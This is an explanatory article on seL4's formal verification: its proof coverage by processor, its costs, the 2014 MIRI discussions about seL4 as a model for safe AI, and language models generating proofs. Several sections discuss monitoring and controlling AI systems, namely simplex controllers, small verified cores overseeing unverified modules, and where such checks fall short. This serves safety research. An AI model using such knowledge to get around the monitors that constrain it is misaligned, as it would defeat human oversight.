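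At the usual optimisation level, O2, the check succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. Of the other 52, 23 were machine-interface functions, 15 contained code inlined from them, one had a nested loop, and 13 failed because of shortcomings in the tool. A user who wanted the full check in 2014 therefore had to compile the kernel at O1, which typically reduced its speed by 15–25%, and by 38% on the fast message route.

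The new check replaced trust in GCC, the linker and the team's reading of C with trust in the checking tool, its solvers and the ARM model. A compiler bug now matters only if the tool also fails to detect the resulting mismatch. This assumption is much weaker, though Isabelle's small core does not check this step end to end as it does the other proofs.

The seL4 Foundation now lists machine-code correctness for all the verified C code on 32-bit Arm, including the fast message route. Its list of configurations omits this result for RISC-V, but its RISC-V announcement includes it. *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?* (Heiser, 2025) also includes the RISC-V result. None of these sources gives such a result for 64-bit Arm or x86.

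### Which processors have which proofs

The table combines the Foundation's list of configurations with its more recent announcements, as of late 2026. "No" means these sources report no completed proof.

| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with floating point or virtual-machine support | Yes | No | No | No |
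| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast message route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast message route | No | No | No |
| Real-time (MCS) variant on RISC-V | Yes, since 2026 | No | No | No |
| Real-time (MCS) variant on 32-bit Arm | Only down to the executable specification | No | No | No |
| Multicore | No | No | No | No |

MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, in which urgent and less important tasks share a processor. This variant lets a designer limit how much processor time a task may use. Heiser's example is a network driver that gets at most 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves enough time for a control loop to meet its deadline. To guarantee deadlines, designers also need to know how long the kernel itself can take. The team first analysed this for an older Arm processor in 2011 and recently did the same for open-source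 RISC-V cores. Proofcraft plans to bring the MCS proof to 64-bit Arm next.

The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules work until the third quarter of 2028 on a multikernel configuration for multicore processors, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

A proof also applies only to particular boards, since details such as the memory layout differ between them. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) presented a project to extend the proofs to many more boards. According to the roadmap, verification support now exists for all the Arm platforms, and the project aims to let people add new ones without help from verification experts.

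### From the kernel to whole systems

The security theorems assume that the system starts with the right capabilities in the right places. To help with this, the team created capDL, a language in which a designer lists every object and capability the system should contain, and a start-up program that builds the system from this list. The team proved that the program either halts or produces exactly the listed objects and capabilities, apart from their physical addresses. In 2014 that proof covered the program's design but not yet its C code. The Foundation currently lists verified initialisation only for 32-bit Arm.

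The cynic's objection also matters in practice when people try to verify programs that run on seL4. Such proofs rely on the manual's description of each system call, and nobody has yet fully proved that the abstract specification matches those descriptions. Trustworthy Systems' *Closing the Kernel-Userland Gap* describes a project to supply the missing proofs. Calls that wait for another program are the hardest. A program that calls seL4_Recv may sleep until another program sends a signal, and the kernel may handle any number of unrelated calls and interrupts in the meantime. The proof has to show that none of these disturbs what the sleeping program relies on. In July 2026 Sison wrote that apparently no kernel project had yet attempted such a proof, and that the proofs for a few seL4 cases were almost complete.

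In September 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reported a proof, built with AI agents, of the small teaching kernel xv6 and of programs running on it. The proof covers the wait call, which pauses a program until another finishes, and a shell that runs another program. The kernel's specification and proof are general, so verifying another program requires new proofs only about the user-level code.

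## Klein on safe AI, and seL4 as an example in AI safety, from 2014

On 11 February 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an interview with Klein (MIRI, 2014). Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, asked Klein how far the methods behind seL4 might extend to much larger and more autonomous systems.

### Klein's answers to MIRI

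Muehlhauser asked whether anyone was likely to verify a program of seL4's size that nobody had designed for proof. Klein thought it possible but so much more expensive that nobody was likely to try it soon, though this could change in five to ten years. He also thought it undesirable, because if a proof exposes a serious problem after everything else is finished, the developers may have no good way to fix it. A team that plans for proof from the start tends towards designs that make it obvious why the system works, and in Klein's experience those designs were also more elegant.

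The next question was whether engineers would understand a verified program 10,000 times bigger than seL4 better or worse than a Bayes net of similar complexity. (A Bayes net is a graph of variables linked by probabilities, and an engineer can at least query it about any one of them.) Klein did not choose between the two. He said that complexity tends to grow with size, and that engineers deal with it through abstraction, modularity and architecture. As an example of abstraction, he gave the London Underground map, which leaves out the bends in the track because passengers don't need them. In the seL4 project, abstraction helped only later, in the security proofs. MIRI quotes Klein as saying that the integrity proof was 20 times less expensive than the original code proof.

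To show what architecture can do, Klein described a critical device with a trusted logging component, whose log files no other component may change. In a monolithic system, someone would have to prove that every component with write access never changes the log, or else verify the access control of a whole file system. A designer can instead put a small filter in front of the file system that refuses requests to write to the log. The filter is easy to prove correct, but it works only if nothing can bypass it, which a verified kernel can guarantee.

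Klein saw two roles for probability. Some programs use chance, such as the FireWire protocol, which makes certain decisions by a virtual coin flip, and people can still prove definite claims about them. Probability can also describe how much a proof should raise confidence in a real system. On this point Klein followed John Rushby of the research institute SRI, who separates the probability that a system is correct from uncertainty about the world. A perfectly verified machine may still overheat or be destroyed. Klein therefore saw little point in verifying a system whose surroundings are so random that even the best design would be right only half the time. He expected verification to be of great benefit where people can state the requirements precisely.

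For autonomous vehicles, Klein suggested a "simplex architecture" with two controllers. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a simple one, which engineers can check thoroughly, monitors whether the aircraft stays within safe limits. After a fault or an attack, the simple controller takes over and flies the aircraft home or lands it in a free spot. Klein called this a good first step that would not work for everything.

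MIRI's summary of the interview makes a stronger claim about systems that reason for themselves than Klein did. According to the summary, if you could make a system with truly unexpected behaviour, "then you couldn't make it safe". Klein said that "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". A system might be safe even if nobody can prove it, and he added that people would have to deal with such a system more as they deal with other people than with machines. He also allowed that a system that does its own reasoning could be safe if someone shows that the reasoning is sound and explores what it implies in the situations the system is likely to meet. He considered this computationally very hard and thought such systems closer to science fiction than reality. That last judgement is now out of date, since AI agents write proofs about kernels.

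### Muehlhauser's verified core

Three weeks earlier, Muehlhauser had used seL4 as a model for AI in a conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a paraphrase, so the wording may not be exactly theirs. Muehlhauser imagined an agent that uses whatever works for vision and movement but has a fairly small, rigorously verified core, just as Klein verified seL4 but not the drivers on top of it. He suggested that in a couple of decades such a core might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4 and make the AI's central decisions, with complicated, unverified planning modules outside it. He conceded that this would not settle what values to give an AI smarter than people.

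Steinhardt said researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement. He thought it was much harder to write formal requirements that match what people intuitively want, and few people worked on that problem. He also doubted that the case for proving AI systems safe was a "slam-dunk". Muehlhauser answered that he was making only the usual argument for verifying safety-critical software, that a proof of some desirable properties of the core gives a better guarantee than testing alone. This argument doesn't depend on any particular view about superintelligence.

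The comparison with seL4 is weakest where Muehlhauser's core makes decisions. seL4 makes very few decisions, and its integrity theorem holds whatever a driver's code does, except for direct memory access. A core that chooses actions depends on what the unverified modules report to it. If the vision module wrongly reports an empty road, a proved core may compute the right action for an empty road and still hit a pedestrian. Unlike the kernel proof, the core's proof would need assumptions about the quality of those reports. Klein's simplex controller is closer to seL4 because it only limits what the complex part can do, although it also depends on the sensors that measure those limits.

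### Which of seL4's advantages an AI system has

The seL4 team could write down what the kernel should do and design the code for proof, and they had to model only a narrow interface to the hardware. Much of the software around an AI model can have the same advantages, because it is ordinary code with a limited job. At the seL4 Summit (2026), Ihor Kuz of Kry10, whose operating system is based on seL4, presented a safety manual that separates the software running a machine from the software that stops it when a person comes too near. The kernel's isolation helps protect the stopping software from faults in the running software, and it would give the same protection if a neural network ran the machine.

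A trained network is much harder to prove correct. Klein recommends designing a system so that its behaviour is obvious, but training sets a network's numbers automatically, so no designer can arrange them that way. Engineers can specify the arithmetic exactly, but they have no agreed formula for "recognise a child in the road", which is an example of Steinhardt's difficulty. The interface is also not narrow. Muehlhauser raised with Klein a 1999 argument by Levitt that nobody can model in advance every object and event a robot may meet in an uncontrolled environment.

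Klein's reply to Levitt, that designers do not have to predict everything if they can handle whole classes of problems, is also the best one available to Muehlhauser. A self-driving car only needs to know that something is in the way, not whether it is an animal, debris or a small child. It also does not have to be perfect, just a lot safer than human drivers. On this view, people can leave the network unverified and prove something about a simple check on what it does. The reply is convincing for vehicles, where a monitor can measure the danger and a safe fallback usually exists. It is harder to apply to an AI system that gives advice or writes software, because a harmful answer may look like any other and there is no safe fallback like landing in a free spot.

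Anjana Rajan, whose company Atalanta works on software assurance, raised a different objection in a keynote at the summit. In her abstract, she names seL4 as one of the verified building blocks now available, but writes that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability." Every component may behave as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable, and she expects this gap to widen as infrastructure becomes more autonomous and AI-driven. Her objection is compatible with Klein's position, because isolation prevents the interactions a designer has forbidden, but someone still has to work out whether the permitted ones make the system safe as a whole.

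### What the proof cost

Even where people can write a specification, few have carried out a proof. Klein and colleagues put the design and implementation of seL4 at 2.2 person-years and the proof at about 20, or roughly half a working day of proof for each line of C. Only 11 of those 20 person-years were specific to seL4. The rest went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, though writers on AI and verification often cite only the total. The team estimated that building and proving a similar kernel would take 8 person-years.

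The team puts the cost of seL4 at $362 a line. The rule of thumb for conventional certification at a high level is $1,000 a line, which makes seL4 a little under three times cheaper. The 2009 paper mistakenly printed the conventional figure as $10,000, which would make seL4 almost thirty times cheaper.

Changing the code also means repairing the proof, and the effort depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it affects. The seL4 designers once added reply capabilities, which let a program answer whoever called it. This changed less than 5% of the code, yet repairing the proof took about one person-year.

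### Language models and seL4's own lemmas

In 2014 Klein hoped that tools which generate code and proofs together from a specification would make verification much cheaper. Language models have since become another way to do this. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is among the best uses for them, because the proof checker rejects an invented step and the model has to try again. seL4 is a natural test because it has tens of thousands of theorems with public, human-written proofs.

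Early results were poor. In an experiment called Selene, GPT-4 tried to prove 340 seL4 theorems, and its best average success rate was 27%. Another, FVEL, trained smaller models on seL4 proofs and reported a success rate of less than 10% on a broader set of theorems.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, did much better by treating each proof as a search:

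1. A small language model, trained on the individual steps of existing seL4 proofs, reads what remains to be proved and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each step. If it rejects one, a program attempts a repair, for example by replacing the name of a lemma that doesn't exist with the closest real name.
3. Other tools discard any resulting goal that duplicates an earlier one or has a counterexample.
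4. The search continues from the goals that the model's own probabilities favour. If it fails, Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which passes goals to automatic provers, attempts the most promising ones.

With a model of 7 billion parameters, this method proved 77.6% of the test theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It still proved 67.6% of the theorems about system initialisation, a part of the project absent from the training data. But most of the theorems it proved had short proofs. Its success rate fell to about 20% when the human proof was longer than ten lines. Overall, the theorems it proved accounted for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs.

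Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model of the same size to write a whole proof at once, without consulting Isabelle along the way. Given up to 256 attempts per theorem, it proved 341 of 660, or 51.7%. Among the larger test files, it did worst on the one about the C code, proving 13 of 46. The team also gave the model the definitions and lemmas used in each human proof, help that an engineer starting a new proof would not have. The two success rates are hard to compare because both the theorems and the help differed.

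Neither experiment measures how much of the original 11 person-years a model could have saved. People had already found the invariants and broken the main theorem into lemmas, so the models only had to prove statements that were known to be true. But these were small models. He and colleagues also gave two leading systems of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the theorem that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling pointers, which a human had proved in three steps. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages, and both cited lemmas that do not exist. Less than a year later, AI agents had helped build the proof of the whole teaching kernel xv6, which is a much better guide to what the technology can now do.

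### Proofs for software nobody designed for proof

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem took on the kind of code Klein had advised against verifying. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) explains that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes.

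The teams turned these existing tests into theorems that cover every input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems guarantee, within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, and a program of 18,000 instructions needed some 600,000 of them. The seL4 proof of 2009 had about 200,000 lines. No human team could maintain proofs on Anthropic's scale by hand, so the approach depends on machines to repair them when the code changes.

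These theorems are much weaker than seL4's. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes a property, which should always or never be true, from a specification, which describes what a system does. Anthropic's proofs establish a property of the code directly. A library that decompressed every file into the wrong text could satisfy the no-crash theorem, while the seL4 theorem excludes any behaviour that the specification does not allow. The library proofs also cover only the 239 tested entry points, whereas seL4's cover every system call, in sequences of any length. In one respect the library proofs are stronger than the 2009 seL4 proof, because they concern the compiled code.

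In the same project, Claude came closer to functional correctness by proving that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to its published standard, RFC 1950. The specification already existed, and the proof had to deal with code written for other purposes. Klein had guessed in 2014 that such work might become practical in five to ten years, so he was only slightly early. His worry about finding problems too late has also eased for some kinds of bug. Claude found hundreds of errors, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat, and prepared fixes for them. But a buffer overflow usually has a local fix, while a design flaw like those the first seL4 proof exposed may require changes throughout a program.

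As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) writes that people used to ask how to prove something about a program and now ask what they can prove about it. He is optimistic about the field but says that the label "formally verified" alone gives him little confidence, because people use it for very different things. Some seL4 developers already divide the work this way. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University told the seL4 Summit about a framework in which AI agents write models, code and tests for systems on seL4, while people step in at set points to work on the design, specify and validate the properties, and audit the results.
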